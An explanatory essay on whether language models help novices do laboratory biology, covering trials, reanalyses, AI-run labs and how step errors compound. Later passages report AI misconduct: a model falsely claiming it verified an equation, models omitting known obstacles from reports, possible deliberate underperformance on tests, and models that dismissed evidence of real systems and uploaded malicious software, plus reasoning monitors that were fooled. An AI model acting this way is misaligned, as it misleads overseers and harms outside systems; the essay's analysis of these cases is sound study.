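Language models can approach the problem using what scientists have written about each gene. Menghua Wu and colleagues tested this in *Contextualizing biological perturbation experiments through language* (2025), with questions that included whether changing one gene would alter the activity of another, and in which direction. Standard ways of prompting a language model did poorly, as did existing specialised methods. The researchers then built a system that gave a language model summaries of the genes and results from related experiments, and it equalled or beat the specialised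 methods. Because the model was given this evidence, the improvement shows more about how well it can use relevant results than about what it already knows about cells.

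## Trials with people and laboratories

A model can recommend the right experiment and still be of little use to someone with no laboratory experience. Researchers directly measure how much models help people, known as uplift, by giving some people access to models and others only the internet, then comparing what the two groups achieve. Few researchers have done this in a real laboratory. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) point out in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* that earlier hands-on studies were short, had ten participants or fewer, or both. Their trial had 153 participants and lasted eight weeks.

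### Novices with and without models

Active Site, a nonprofit that measures what AI can do in synthetic biology, ran the trial in the summer of 2025. Most participants were undergraduates, and none had more than two weeks of practice in the main techniques. Active Site randomly assigned 77 of them to use language models and the internet, and the other 76 to use the internet alone. The models were the best that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic offered at the time, including o3, Gemini 2.5 and Claude Opus 4, with their safety filters turned off. Everyone took a four-hour course in using language models before learning which group they were in.

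The participants had five tasks, each with a goal but no instructions. They had to find a procedure, choose materials from an inventory that also listed irrelevant ones, and work out how to use the equipment. They could try as often as they liked. Three of the five, the core tasks, represented the main stages of making a virus from its genetic sequence: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a research virus that can't reproduce by itself. The scientists who assessed the samples didn't know which group each one came from.

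| Task | With models | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring out tiny volumes of liquid | 82% | 78% |
| Growing cells (core) | 69% | 55% |
| Assembling DNA (core) | 16% | 18% |
| Producing the virus (core) | 18% | 12% |
| Measuring RNA | 10% | 7% |
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% |

Before the trial, the researchers chose completion of all three core tasks as the main outcome. Four people with models and five people without them completed all three.

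The clearest sign of a benefit was in cell culture (growing cells), where 68.8% of people with models succeeded, compared with 55.3% of those without. If the models made no difference, a lead at least this large would occur by chance about 6% of the time (P = 0.059), just above the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance. People with models also succeeded about six days earlier on average.

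Among the 128 people who attended at least 35 of the 39 sessions, the gap in cell culture was wider (79.7% against 62.5%) and statistically significant. This comparison is less reliable because people decided whether to keep attending after they knew their group, so those who stayed in one group may have differed from those who stayed in the other.

### What nine completions can and cannot rule out

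The usual way to compare the two groups is to divide one success rate by the other:

RR = (4/77) / (5/76) = 0.79.

This risk ratio would mean that people with models were about a fifth less likely to finish, but its 95% confidence interval runs from 0.24 to 2.62. If the true rate without models is 6.6%, the true rate with them could plausibly be from under 2% to about 17%. One more completion in the group with models would have made the two rates almost equal, and two more would have put that group ahead.

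Before the results were known, subject experts and people with a record of accurate forecasts predicted that 12% of participants (about 9 people) would finish without models and 27% (about 21) with them. The trial clearly contradicts the second figure and makes a gain of 15 percentage points very unlikely under these conditions. But the forecasters also expected models to multiply the success rate by 2.25, which is inside the confidence interval. They may have misjudged how hard the tasks were for everyone but been roughly right about the relative benefit of models.

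The trial could easily have missed a moderate benefit. Hong and colleagues calculate that it had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, which are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. Doubling the odds would have raised the success rate from 6.6% to about 12%. They had designed the trial expecting much higher success rates, based on pilot tests and expert advice.

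A few capable participants probably account for most of the completions. In the group with models, 16% assembled the DNA and 18% produced the virus. If these successes had been unrelated, about 3% would have done both, but 5.2% did both and also grew the cells. With so few completions, the effect of the models could easily be hidden if one group happened to get more of these capable participants.

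### Progress on separate steps

Hong and colleagues also combined the results of all five tasks in one statistical model, which allows for differences between tasks and between people. They estimate that someone with a language model is 1.42 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind as someone without one. The 95% credible interval is 0.74 to 2.62, meaning that, under the statistical model's assumptions, the true figure has a 95% probability of being in this range. The interval for the 0.79 ratio, which is a separate estimate, happens to have the same upper limit.

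This analysis gives an 85.5% probability that models help at all. It is weaker evidence than a result on the main outcome would have been, because the researchers chose it after the trial. Still, it makes a very large benefit unlikely. If models had made novices five times as likely to succeed at each task, the results for individual tasks would have shown it, even with few people completing all of them.

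The researchers also divided the four main tasks into 22 steps and counted how many people in each group reached each one. The group with models was ahead at every step except the last step of assembling DNA. These 21 leads are not independent evidence, because people who never start a task can't reach its later steps, and a lead at the first step therefore tends to carry through to the others. More people with models started the tasks, so the models may have helped partly by getting people started.

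If getting started was the main obstacle, a longer trial might have found a larger difference in completions. The participants had 156 hours in the laboratory, or about four full working weeks. The trial can't show whether people who had reached the later steps would have finished with more time or remained stuck there.

### How the participants used the models

Participants who could use language models sent them an average of 23 prompts a day, but both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single model. Between the second and eighth weeks, people without models became more convinced that a model would have helped them, while people with models became less convinced that the models had helped.

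Heavier use of the models didn't predict success at growing cells. This is only weak evidence that using them more doesn't help, because people who run into trouble have more reason to ask for advice. Uploading more photographs didn't predict success either, and 40% of the group never uploaded any, so they couldn't use the models to assess the state of their cells from images.

The benefit also depended on the task. According to Hong and colleagues, the models gave participants usable step-by-step instructions for growing cells, but often recommended the wrong materials or produced incorrect sequences for assembling DNA. Participants with models asked for their first materials sooner than those without, but were no more likely to ask for the right ones.

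### What the notebooks showed

To assemble DNA, participants first had to choose the right pieces from a supplied set and a suitable way to join them, which takes no manual skill. In the original trial data, 60 people in the group with language models requested materials, and 56 of them requested the right ones. Only 12 went on to make the correct product, so it looked as if nearly everyone had a sound plan and most then failed in the lab work.

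*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) reports a reanalysis by SecureBio and the research organisation RAND that leads to a different conclusion. Many of the 56 participants had requested several pieces of DNA, only some of which were right, so their requests didn't show that they knew which pieces to use. The researchers therefore read the participants' laboratory notebooks to find out which pieces each person had used in their last attempt.

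| Stage, group with models | Original coding | Notebooks |
|---|---|---|
| Requested materials | 60 | 60 |
| Chose the right pieces | 56 | 33 |
| Also chose a method that would work | – | 29 |
| Made the correct product | 12 | 12 |
| Success rate in the hands-on part | 21% | up to 41% |

Of the 48 people who requested materials but failed, 31 had a plan that could not have worked, and the other 17 had a workable plan. Flawed plans therefore account for more of the failures in this task, but lack of practical skill still explains a large share.

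The 41% is an upper estimate. Rodriguez and colleagues point out that nobody can know whether the people with the wrong pieces or method would also have made a mistake at the bench. People who planned well may also have been more careful or capable, in which case the others would have succeeded less than 41% of the time even with a correct plan.

Transcripts of the participants' conversations show that the models often gave incorrect advice. But the recount includes only the group with models. People who had just the internet may have chosen the wrong pieces as often or more often, and their success rate for the whole task was about the same. The recount explains many of the failures in the model group, but it can't show how much better that group would have done than the internet group with correct advice.

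Rodriguez and colleagues also compared the advice of older and newer models. They found that 2026 models no longer make several serious mistakes that mid-2025 models made. The older models also handled poorly written prompts much worse, which matters because novices often don't know which details to include. Rodriguez and colleagues therefore expect that a new trial could find greater uplift.

With better advice, about 32% of the group might have succeeded at this one task, compared with 16% in the actual trial and 18% of the people without models. This rough estimate assumes that all 60 people used a correct plan and that 41% of them, about 25 people, then made the right product. It is optimistic because it applies the upper estimate to everyone and assumes that novices would follow correct advice. Those who succeeded would also still have to complete the other two core tasks.

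New models appear faster than researchers can run such trials. In a 2026 post for METR, which evaluates AI models, Luca Righetti writes that companies released four leading models during this trial, which he helped run. He proposes a new trial about every six months. This one cost $1.9 million, but he thinks finding people who can organise such a study is harder than finding the money.

### Novices answering questions on a computer

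*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), published in the same month as the trial, had a very different result. Novices answered difficult biology questions and did programming tasks on a computer, with up to 13 hours for the longest ones. Access to models raised their accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. The main models were o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and others of the same generation as those in the laboratory trial, so the difference can't be due to newer models.

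The study reports that novices were 4.16 times as accurate with models as without them, but this figure is an odds ratio, and accuracy rose by a factor of about 3.4. Ten people without a scientific background answered the written questions, alternating between tasks with and without models. Another 47 people with technical backgrounds and programming experience did the longer tasks, usually one each.

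On the Virology Capabilities Test, the strictly scored test of practical laboratory problems, novices averaged 5.1% without models and 27.7% with them, while experts averaged 22.2%. Novices with models beat the expert average on three of the four tests that had one. The exception was SecureBio's molecular biology test, where they scored 25.3% and experts scored 32.5%.

Models alone often scored higher than novices who used them. On the molecular biology test, the best model alone scored 49.2%, nearly twice the score of novices who used models. Zhang and colleagues also found that people who deferred more to the models tended to score higher.

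Humanity's Last Exam was an exception. Novices with models scored 27.8% on it, while the best model alone scored 21.1%. Zhang and colleagues suggest that people add something when questions are more open. But at least part of the gap has simpler explanations. A few participants found the exam's questions online in full, and participants could search the web, while the models tested alone may not have been able to.

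### Why the two studies differ

In the computer study, researchers graded answers that the model could produce itself, so when it named the right option, the novice only had to pass it on. Nobody graded the model's advice in the laboratory, where a participant had to understand it, find the materials, carry out each step and notice when something went wrong. Advice that would earn full marks on a written test could fail at any of these points.

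The studies also differed in who wrote the questions. Experts wrote them for the computer study, so the prompts contained the relevant facts in the correct technical terms, while novices in the laboratory had to describe their own problems. Someone who doesn't know that a detail matters will leave it out, and may then be unable to tell that the answer is wrong. Some participants in the computer study also had experience testing language models, so they may have been better at using them than most novices.

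How much a model helps also depends on what the internet already provides. In one of the computer tasks, a virology design problem, everyone received the scientific paper containing the key information. Participants with models scored no better, averaging 53.4% compared with 58.2% for those without. Mistakes in how the researchers presented this task make the result less certain. But if a model helps mainly by finding the right information, it should help less where that information is easy to find, and growing cells is a common technique with many instructional videos.

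Part of the contrast comes from how the results are expressed. Accuracy on the computer tasks started at 5%, so a gain of about 12 percentage points more than tripled it. The gain in cell culture was slightly larger, at 13.5 points, but the success rate started at 55.3% and could not have doubled. Odds ratios, which account for the different starting points, still favour the computer study, at 4.16 against roughly 1.8 for cell culture. The real difference is therefore smaller than a comparison of "no significant effect" with "four times as accurate" suggests, and it is concentrated in the harder laboratory tasks.

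Righetti points out that a trial measures a combination of what a model can do and how well people use it, so its result could underestimate what people later achieve with the model. People get better at working with a model over months, and other developers build tools around it. But participants in the laboratory trial had a fully equipped lab and separate tasks with clear goals. Hong and colleagues left out acquiring materials and setting up a laboratory, and they simplified some of the work. Novices without this support would probably have finished even less often.

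### The dispute over tacit knowledge

The two studies have become part of an older argument about whether inexperienced people can do advanced biology from written instructions. One side holds that much of the necessary know-how is tacit, and that scientists pick it up by watching colleagues and working with people who know different tricks. If so, even accurate instructions will not be enough. Hong and colleagues lean towards this view, suggesting that a video can convey sterile technique, or the look of healthy cells, better than a conversation with a model.

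Jia, Bostock, Mak and their co-authors argue in *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier* (2026) that the idea of a "tacit knowledge" barrier groups together very different skills. The team, SecureBio scientists with about 60 years of combined laboratory experience, estimates how long a novice would need to learn each kind of skill.

| Skill | Estimated time to learn |
|---|---|
| Basic manual techniques | Days with supervision, weeks without |
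| Carrying out a whole procedure in order and on time | Weeks to months |
| Recognising common failures | Weeks to months |
| Adapting a procedure to local conditions | Months to years |
| Diagnosing failures that nobody has documented | Years |

In their view, only the skills near the bottom of the table are a serious barrier, and many procedures don't require those skills. They cite the roughly 131,500 biology degrees that US institutions awarded in 2022 and the 7,500 students who take part in iGEM each year. These figures show that many people can learn the basics, but most of those people had teachers, so they are weaker evidence about someone working alone with a model, which is the case in dispute.

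The laboratory trial supports each side on a different point. More than half of the people who had only the internet learned cell culture in eight weeks, although experts had expected it to be difficult because it relies on tacit knowledge. About 80% of all participants measured out tiny volumes accurately, which is the most basic manual skill. Both results fit the short learning times at the top of the table. But only about one participant in 17 completed all three core tasks, and most participants with a correct plan for assembling DNA still failed.

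Those failures don't prove that the missing skills can't be put into words. Eight weeks is close to the shortest time Jia and colleagues allow for learning to carry out a procedure, so many participants may have needed more practice rather than a teacher. The notebooks also showed that 31 people had followed an unworkable plan, so part of what had looked like a lack of tacit knowledge was a mistake that anyone could have corrected in a sentence.

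Language models complicate the argument because their strengths don't follow the order of the table. GPT-6 Astra beats strong experts at written troubleshooting, a skill near the bottom of the table, but it can't supply manual skill. If a novice can learn the manual skills in weeks and a model can supply the judgement, together they might get further than either side of the argument expects, provided the novice notices problems and describes them well enough to the model.

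Researchers could separate the two explanations by adding a third group to such a trial and giving it a correct written plan from the start. If these people still failed as often as the others, the main obstacle would be manual skill and experience. If many more of them succeeded, the main obstacle would be poor advice, which better models could fix.

### Models that work with a laboratory

Models have also been tested in the laboratory without novices. In December 2025, OpenAI reported an experiment with Red Queen Bio, a biosecurity startup. According to Axios' *GPT-5 demonstrates ability to do novel lab work* (2025), the two companies built a framework for testing how models perform in the wet lab. They gave GPT-5 a tightly controlled version of molecular cloning, the same broad field as the trial's DNA task. Digital Watch's *OpenAI’s GPT-5 shows a breakthrough in wet lab biology* describes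 several rounds of experiments and reports that laboratory tests confirmed new mechanisms the model had proposed.

This result is stronger evidence of scientific ability than a high score on a faulty-protocol test, because the suggestions had to work with real materials. It doesn't contradict the novices' results, because they had to learn a procedure from scratch, while GPT-5 had to improve one that the laboratory could already carry out. The system was also set up to measure improvements, so the effect of each suggestion was clear. Novices usually learn much less from a failed experiment, since a bad plan and a clumsy step can produce the same poor result.

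**AutoDNA** is a laboratory in which AI agents turn a request in ordinary language into a molecular biology experiment, and machines do most of the hands-on work. Researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University built it and described it in *Nature* in 2026. *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents* (Turner, 2026) explains that the agents plan the work and coordinate the instruments that carry it out. In one demonstration, the system stored a digital message in DNA and then read it back. In another, it optimised DNA production.

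People still did a good deal of the work:

- They built and configured the laboratory.
- They prepared the chemicals and replaced supplies as they ran out.
- They stepped in after a few equipment failures.
- They interpreted some of the results.

Turner concludes that the system still depends on human expertise, even if the person who requests an experiment has none. Much of the tacit knowledge has gone into setting up the machines, and someone without access to such a laboratory gains nothing from it. The demonstrations involved only DNA and related molecules, so they didn't test how the agents would handle living cells, which vary more and can die between steps. The researchers also didn't measure how much the system would help a novice.

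Before the instruments run, AutoDNA tests the agents' code in a simulation, which can catch mistakes such as an instruction to measure a sample that is not yet in the instrument. The simulation serves as a simple world model, but it is a separate program that engineers wrote, so a successful run doesn't show that the language model could have foreseen such mistakes by itself. The simulation also can't be used to judge whether an experiment is a good idea. In a commentary accompanying the paper, James Zou notes that preventing operating errors is different from screening experiments for misuse.

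Sequitur Research has tested a newer model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in a simulated laboratory. The evaluation, described in OpenAI's system card for the model, measured how much of a long experiment it could carry out alone. As Turner quotes the card, the model had to change the DNA of three harmless organisms and design a two-stage check of the results. The work would take several weeks in a real laboratory. The model had to design the experiment, operate instruments, handle samples, recover from mistakes and interpret the data, without guidance once a run had started.

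The simulation covers more of the process than any of the written tests, because an early mistake changes what the model has to deal with later. It also involves no novice, so poor prompts and poor lab technique can't lower the score. But the simulated facility was advanced and well resourced, with support available to the model. Like GeneBench-Pro's simulated data, the simulation also leaves out any problems that its designers didn't plan.

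OpenAI calls the evaluation exploratory and has not decided what result would count as concerning uplift. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the company classes GPT-6.2 Astra as "High" for biological and chemical capability. That rating is the company's judgement about when to apply stronger safeguards, not an estimate of how many novices would succeed with the model's help. To test how well Sequitur's simulation predicts real work, researchers could have the same model direct the same harmless experiment in a physical laboratory and compare where the two attempts fail.

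## Which errors would matter for dangerous plans

Language models still misjudge speeds, misread gels and choose poor experiments, but error rates alone don't show that they couldn't do much harm. A dangerous plan is one that would seriously hurt people if it worked, whether a person carries it out with a model's advice or a model carries it out as an agent. Some errors would stop such a plan, some would only delay it, and others would make no difference.

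### Four questions about an error

Four questions help to tell these cases apart:

1. Does the plan depend on the fact that the model got wrong?
2. Does the error show before it becomes costly?
3. Can feedback, a tool or another person correct it?
4. Does the planner know that it may be wrong?

Suppose a model estimates that the ball leaves the table at 1.2 m/s when the true speed is 1.5 m/s. If the goal is only to get the ball onto the floor, the error doesn't matter. If the goal is to land it in a cup, the cup will be about 12 cm too close to the table. With a spare ball, someone can move the cup and try again. If there is only one ball and a replacement takes a month to arrive, the same error is serious.

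The fourth question matters because a planner that can identify its rough estimates can check them before relying on them. Models often fail to identify them, and a planner as overconfident as the Claude models in DominoBench would skip many useful checks.

A model can also know about a problem and not tell the user. OpenAI's July 2026 card describes a case in which GPT-5.6 Sol wrote in a research draft that it had computed and verified an equation, although it knew it had not. When someone challenged this, the model found that the program simply contained the expected answer. OpenAI says such behaviour is rare, but Mowshowitz notes that the newer GPT-6.2 models were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to omit known obstacles from reports on their work. Someone relying on such a report can't correct the error, even if the model could.

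### Sorting the reported errors

The table applies the four questions to errors from earlier tests. The answers are rough judgements and would change with the plan.

| Error | Does the plan depend on it? | When does it show? | What can correct it? | Does the planner know? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misjudged speed in a video | Rarely | At the first attempt | A measurement | Often not |
| Unit slip: 1,460 g of salt instead of 1.46 g | Yes | At once | A check for plausibility | Not until someone checks |
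| Wrong volume: 2.92 g instead of 1.46 g | If the strength matters | When a later step fails | A second calculation | Usually not |
| Wrong ranking of molecular shapes | Rarely | When someone compares it with data | A force field | Unclear |
| Wrong choice of materials | Yes | Late | Someone who knows the procedure | A novice usually doesn't |
| Badly chosen next experiment | It delays the plan | Perhaps never | A hint about what to consider | Usually not |

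The errors cited most often in arguments about physical understanding, such as misjudging a filmed scene, are among the least serious for dangerous plans. Few plans depend on a speed estimated by eye, and measuring speed takes only a cheap tape measure and a stopwatch. The size of an error is also a poor guide to how much it matters. In the salt example, the twofold error threatens the plan more than the thousandfold one because it is harder to notice.

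Choosing the wrong materials is more serious because it happens at the start of a plan and may not be noticed until the end. Many of the novices who failed to assemble DNA had made this mistake, which better advice could have prevented.

A badly chosen experiment is harder to notice because it still works and gives a correct result, just not the most useful one. The planner loses time and materials, and may never learn that another choice would have been better. This error matters most when each experiment is slow or expensive.

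Tools can correct some errors much better than others. A model that can run a good force field, for example, doesn't need to judge molecular shapes itself. No comparable program picks the right materials for an unfamiliar procedure or decides which experiment should come first.

### Why correction matters as much as accuracy

Suppose a plan has n steps, all of which have to succeed. Each step goes right with probability p, and the planner catches and repairs a share c of the errors. If the steps are independent, the whole plan succeeds with probability

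P = [1 − (1 − p)(1 − c)]<sup>n</sup>.

If a plan needs 20 independent steps to succeed, and each succeeds 95% of the time, the plan succeeds about 36% of the time (0.95<sup>20</sup>) without error correction. If the planner catches and corrects half of the errors, each step effectively succeeds 97.5% of the time and the plan succeeds about 60% of the time. If it catches and corrects nine errors in ten, the plan succeeds about 90% of the time.

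| Accuracy of each step | No errors caught | Half caught | Nine in ten caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 1% | 12% | 67% |
| 95% | 36% | 60% | 90% |
| 99% | 82% | 90% | 98% |

A planner that gets 80% of its steps right and repairs 90% of its errors therefore does better than one that gets 95% right and repairs none. Most benchmarks measure something close to p, because they score a single answer. They provide little information about c, which also depends on the task, the tools and the people involved.

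OpenAI reasons similarly about biology. It points out that errors compound across steps, so a single step with a low success rate can hold back a whole project. This is partly why it expects a major change in what models can do only when the success rate at each step is fairly high.

Real steps are rarely independent, which can raise or lower the plan's chance of success. In the extreme case, all 20 steps depend on the same piece of knowledge, so a planner gets either all of them right or all of them wrong, and the plan succeeds 95% of the time instead of 36%. The novice trial may have had a mild form of this dependence, since a few capable participants probably accounted for most of the completions.

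If 19 steps of a plan always work and one never does, the average accuracy is 95%, but the plan always fails. Early errors can also make later steps harder. A wrong reading in the second step may lead to a third step that is sensible given that reading but useless.

A model that misinterprets a procedure may approve its own faulty instructions because it makes the same mistake when it reviews them. It could therefore catch a far smaller share of errors than it does in a test where someone else made them. A second person, a measurement or a program with a different source of information is a better check.

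### What evaluators say about the weaknesses

Evaluators who worked with recent models at length found weaknesses in judgement more than in knowledge. SecureBio's virologists, molecular biologists and bioinformaticians found that GPT-5.6 Sol meaningfully helped experts but still needed human input because its judgement and perspective were limited. According to OpenAI's summary of the assessment, the model planned and carried out a long scientific task and coordinated other AI agents, but had weaknesses in communication and in decisions that involve risk.

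These weaknesses affect how well models correct plans as well as how well they make them. A human reviewer can notice that the model is pursuing the wrong goal or has missed a risk, but a novice is not well placed to do this. The same model may therefore be much more useful to an expert, even though an expert needs less help.

In a separate exercise, two leading experts in pandemic science tested whether a version of GPT-6.2 Astra without safeguards could come up with new biological threats, as Turner reports from OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026). They gave it short, open-ended prompts to imitate someone without specialised knowledge looking for ideas. They concluded that the model was weak at the task and struggled to combine known biological concepts into anything creative or new.

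The exercise involved only two experts, and OpenAI did not publish the details because they could be hazardous. The prompts were also short, so the results show only what someone with little to contribute could get from the model. An expert who supplied part of the idea might have got more.

The newest outside assessment is SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2 December 2026). The model scored about 61% on the Virology Capabilities Test, roughly three percentage points higher than GPT-6 Astra, but did worse than earlier models on molecular biology and highly specialised knowledge. These scores exclude questions the model refused. SecureBio describes the changes as mixed rather than a clear improvement, although the model still scores far above the median expert on these tests.

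Mowshowitz worries that a model could also score low because it recognises a test and deliberately does badly. GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs than its predecessor of recognising when it was being tested. He doubts that it belongs in OpenAI's highest category for biological risk, but he isn't confident.

### Why OpenAI still rates the models as High

OpenAI's framework has two levels for biology and chemistry. A model counts as High if it could meaningfully help novices create known threats, and as Critical if it could either help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat or complete the whole engineering process without a human.

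Weak ideation is therefore evidence against a Critical rating but little evidence against a High one, because someone copying a known threat doesn't need to invent anything. In its September 2026 card, OpenAI names creative ideation as one of the obstacles to reaching Critical. GPT-6 Astra also fell short of the Critical threshold on all four tests of biological design. On one, which involved predicting how small changes to a human protein affect its function, it scored 0.40, where 1 is perfect and the threshold is 0.60. OpenAI says such thresholds are difficult to set, and it relied partly on a survey of 14 outside experts.

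For the High rating, OpenAI assumes that a novice's main obstacle is laboratory skill, especially tacit knowledge and troubleshooting. It bases the rating partly on the four troubleshooting tests described earlier. GPT-6 Astra reached OpenAI's thresholds on all of them except ProtocolQA. However, it passed the multiple-choice test of practical know-how only because OpenAI counted refusals as correct. OpenAI thinks two of the tests the model passed may be saturated.

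The four tests measure what the model can answer, so even a clear pass on all of them would not show what a novice could do with the model, which is what the rating concerns. In the laboratory trial, novices with mid-2025 models were no more likely to complete the core tasks than novices without them. OpenAI accepts that further studies of this kind could change its conclusion and calls the rating precautionary. It also treats the test scores as a lower limit, since better prompts, more time or further training might bring out abilities that the tests missed.

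Developers have used this reasoning since 2025. That July, OpenAI rated its ChatGPT agent as High without definitive evidence that the agent could give such help. A month earlier, *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* (Ho and Berg, 2025) quoted Anthropic's description of its stronger safeguards for Claude Opus 4 as "precautionary and provisional".

The argument for precaution is that people could die if a developer rates a dangerous model too low, which is much worse than some legitimate users facing unnecessary refusals because a harmless model was rated High. A High rating therefore means only that the developer can't confidently rule out that the model would help a novice.

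### Errors that make a model more dangerous

The four questions are about whether an error would ruin the plan. An error that doesn't ruin the plan can still hurt bystanders, so a less accurate model isn't always safer.

In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its models broke into real computer systems during security tests. According to the test instructions, the models were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the real internet. Anthropic found two recurring problems. The models tended to dismiss or misread evidence that their surroundings were real, and they were willing to take harmful actions to finish the task.

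The most serious case involved Claude Mythos 5, which uploaded a malicious software package to a public repository. Fifteen outside systems installed it. The model kept stating that it was in a simulation, despite clear evidence that it wasn't. When it met such evidence, it sometimes reasoned that its next step would work whether its surroundings were real or simulated. The plan didn't depend on which was true, so the model's mistake didn't stop it.

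Anthropic tested how far the mistake explained the behaviour by editing the record of the incident and rerunning the model from there. When the evidence that its surroundings were real was clearer, the model acknowledged possible harm more often but mostly continued. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Other copies of the model, shown the same evidence without the rest of the task, were much more likely to recognise that the system was real. This suggests that the model could interpret the evidence correctly but that its commitment to the task distorted its reasoning. A more accurate picture of the world might not have been enough to prevent the harm.

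An internal research model spent a long time testing whether its surroundings were real and wrongly decided that it was inside a copy of the entire internet. It later realised its mistake and stopped the attack at once. But when Anthropic reran parts of this incident, the model continued the attack in most runs, so the correction may have been luck.

The incidents also show that a monitor can make the same mistake as the model it checks. Anthropic tested new monitors that read a model's reasoning after the event and found that they would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because they accepted the model's argument that nothing was real. Other monitors, which can block actions as they happen, reliably caught this behaviour.

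These cases are limited evidence about physical errors, because the models were working with computers, without the usual safeguards, on tasks that told them to attack something. Anthropic thinks similar behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use, and newer models took harmful actions less often in a recreation of the Mythos 5 incident (about 30% of the time, compared with 80%). Still, the same reasoning applies to an agent that controls laboratory equipment, which may handle real materials carelessly if it wrongly believes that a run is only a simulation. LeCun raises a similar concern about agents that can't predict the effects of their actions.

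### Plans that need little physics

Many harmful plans don't depend on physics, chemistry or biology. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers misuse that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Biological misuse is one of its seven areas, but others include cyber operations, influence operations, surveillance, and scams and fraud. People can carry these out largely through computers and persuasion, so a model's errors about collisions or molecular strain offer almost no protection against them.

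Errors in computer programs are also easier to correct. A faulty program usually fails within seconds, often with an error message that helps explain why, and trying again takes little effort. A failed experiment with living cells may take weeks and have several possible explanations. Persuasion is somewhere in between, because a reply can come quickly but may not show why the attempt failed.

Small gains in reliability at each step can make a long plan much more likely to succeed. OpenAI reports that in tests by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, GPT-5.6 Sol completed a simulated 32-step attack on a company network in 7 of 10 attempts, while GPT-5.5 completed it in 2 of 10. If all steps were independent and equally difficult, these results would correspond to success rates of about 98.9% and 95.1% per step, including steps where the model corrected its own mistakes. A difference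 of less than four percentage points per step would then more than triple the success rate of the whole attack. With only ten attempts per model, the true rates could be quite different.

A second simulated network shows why assuming that every step is equally hard can mislead. If GPT-5.6 Sol had succeeded at each step 98.9% of the time, it would have finished this network's 23 steps in about 77% of attempts. It finished in none of its ten attempts, although it reached step 21 in three. This network had stronger defences, and a few difficult steps were probably enough to stop the model. The institute also cautions that both simulations were smaller and simpler than real company networks.

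Limits in a model's judgement can disappear quickly. In July 2026, OpenAI wrote that GPT-5.6 Sol's main weakness in attacking well-protected software was deciding which leads deserved more work. By September, OpenAI had rated GPT-6 Astra as Critical for cybersecurity, after the model found unknown flaws in a widely used browser and built a working attack without any ideas from human experts. OpenAI kept the model at High for biology and chemistry, where it showed little or no improvement on several of the tests. Faster, cheaper feedback in cybersecurity may partly explain the difference, because it helps a model learn in training and correct itself during a task.

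## Whether the errors show a missing world model

Misread scenes, bad plans and poorly chosen experiments could have separate causes, but LeCun and Marcus attribute many of them to language models' lack of an adequate model of the world. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, argues that the errors don't show that a world model is missing, because minds that have one make similar mistakes.

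### LeCun's argument from action

LeCun argues that if a system can't predict the results of its actions, nobody can be sure that it will act safely or finish its task. According to Brown University, he said in April 2026 that almost none of today's AI agents can make such predictions.

His evidence comes mostly from robots and cars. In Seoul that October, he said that no robot can do what a ten-year-old does without training, and that no car can drive itself everywhere, although teenagers learn to drive within hours (Nam, 2026, *AI pioneer sees Korea's role in developing world model*). He accepts that language models do well at coding and mathematics, which he considers far more predictable than the physical world.

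A robot's failure to load a dishwasher might come from clumsy hands rather than a missing world model. LeCun answered this objection in a September 2026 lecture, which 雷峰网's *Yann LeCun 万字演讲* prints in Chinese. He said engineers can now build robots with the physical abilities of a cat but can't make them clever enough to use those abilities on their own.

He also argues that text can't close the gap, and compares the text used to train a language model with what a child sees by age four. He gave one version of this calculation in 2024, in the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Yann Lecun*, and another in an interview that the Chinese technology site IT之家 reported in November 2026.

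| | 2024 version | 2026 version |
|---|---|---|
| Training text | 10 trillion tokens × 2 bytes = 20 terabytes | 30 trillion tokens × 3 bytes = 90 terabytes |
| Child's visual input | 16,000 waking hours × 20 megabytes a second ≈ 1,150 terabytes | 16,000 waking hours × 2 megabytes a second ≈ 115 terabytes |
| Vision divided by text | about 58 | about 1.3 |

LeCun now estimates that a child takes in only slightly more data than a language model, because he assumes 4.5 times as much text as before and a tenth as much visual data. He still concludes that training on text alone will never produce human-level AI.

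The newer figures don't support that conclusion by themselves, since equal amounts of data can't show that one kind is insufficient. Bytes don't measure how much a learner can get from the data, since a minute of looking at a wall fills as many bytes as a minute of watching balls roll off a table. Children born blind also learn that objects fall. A large amount of video isn't enough either. According to the abstract that Language Log's *AMI not AGI?* reprints, V-JEPA 2 learned from over a million hours of video, more than 60 times a four-year-old's waking life, yet scored only 57.5% on IntPhys 2. The comparison also concerns models trained on text, while many current models learn from images and video too.

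### Marcus's argument from missing records

Marcus looks for the kind of record that a database or chess program keeps. In his June 2025 essay, he argues that nobody can point to where a language model stores information about a character in a story, or to the procedure that updates it.

Marcus's main example of a missing world model is chess. After White's first move there are only 20 possible positions, so a model can reply by copying common openings. By the middle of the game there are billions, and copying no longer works. Language models then begin to make illegal moves. ChatGPT correctly explained that a queen can't jump over a knight, but made that move in a game. The computer scientist Mathieu Acher got OpenAI's reasoning models to make illegal moves after four and six moves. In August 2025, after the release of GPT-5, Marcus wrote that the problems remained.

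The models played unreliably in these games, but an illegal move can have two causes. A model may have lost its record of where the pieces are, or it may still have that record but fail to work out which moves the rules allow. The lack of a visible database is also weak evidence of a missing world model, because nobody can point to the place in a human brain that holds a story character either.

### The argument that prediction builds a model

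The opposing view is that a system can't predict text really well without modelling what the text describes. *The Limits of Next-Token Predictors Have Been Greatly Exaggerated* illustrates this with a doctor's notes about a patient who has a cough and then develops another symptom. A weak model can guess "fever" because "cough" and "fever" often appear together. To predict the rest of many such cases accurately, a model would have to represent how the disease develops and responds to treatment, which is harder than recording what happened, as the doctor did.

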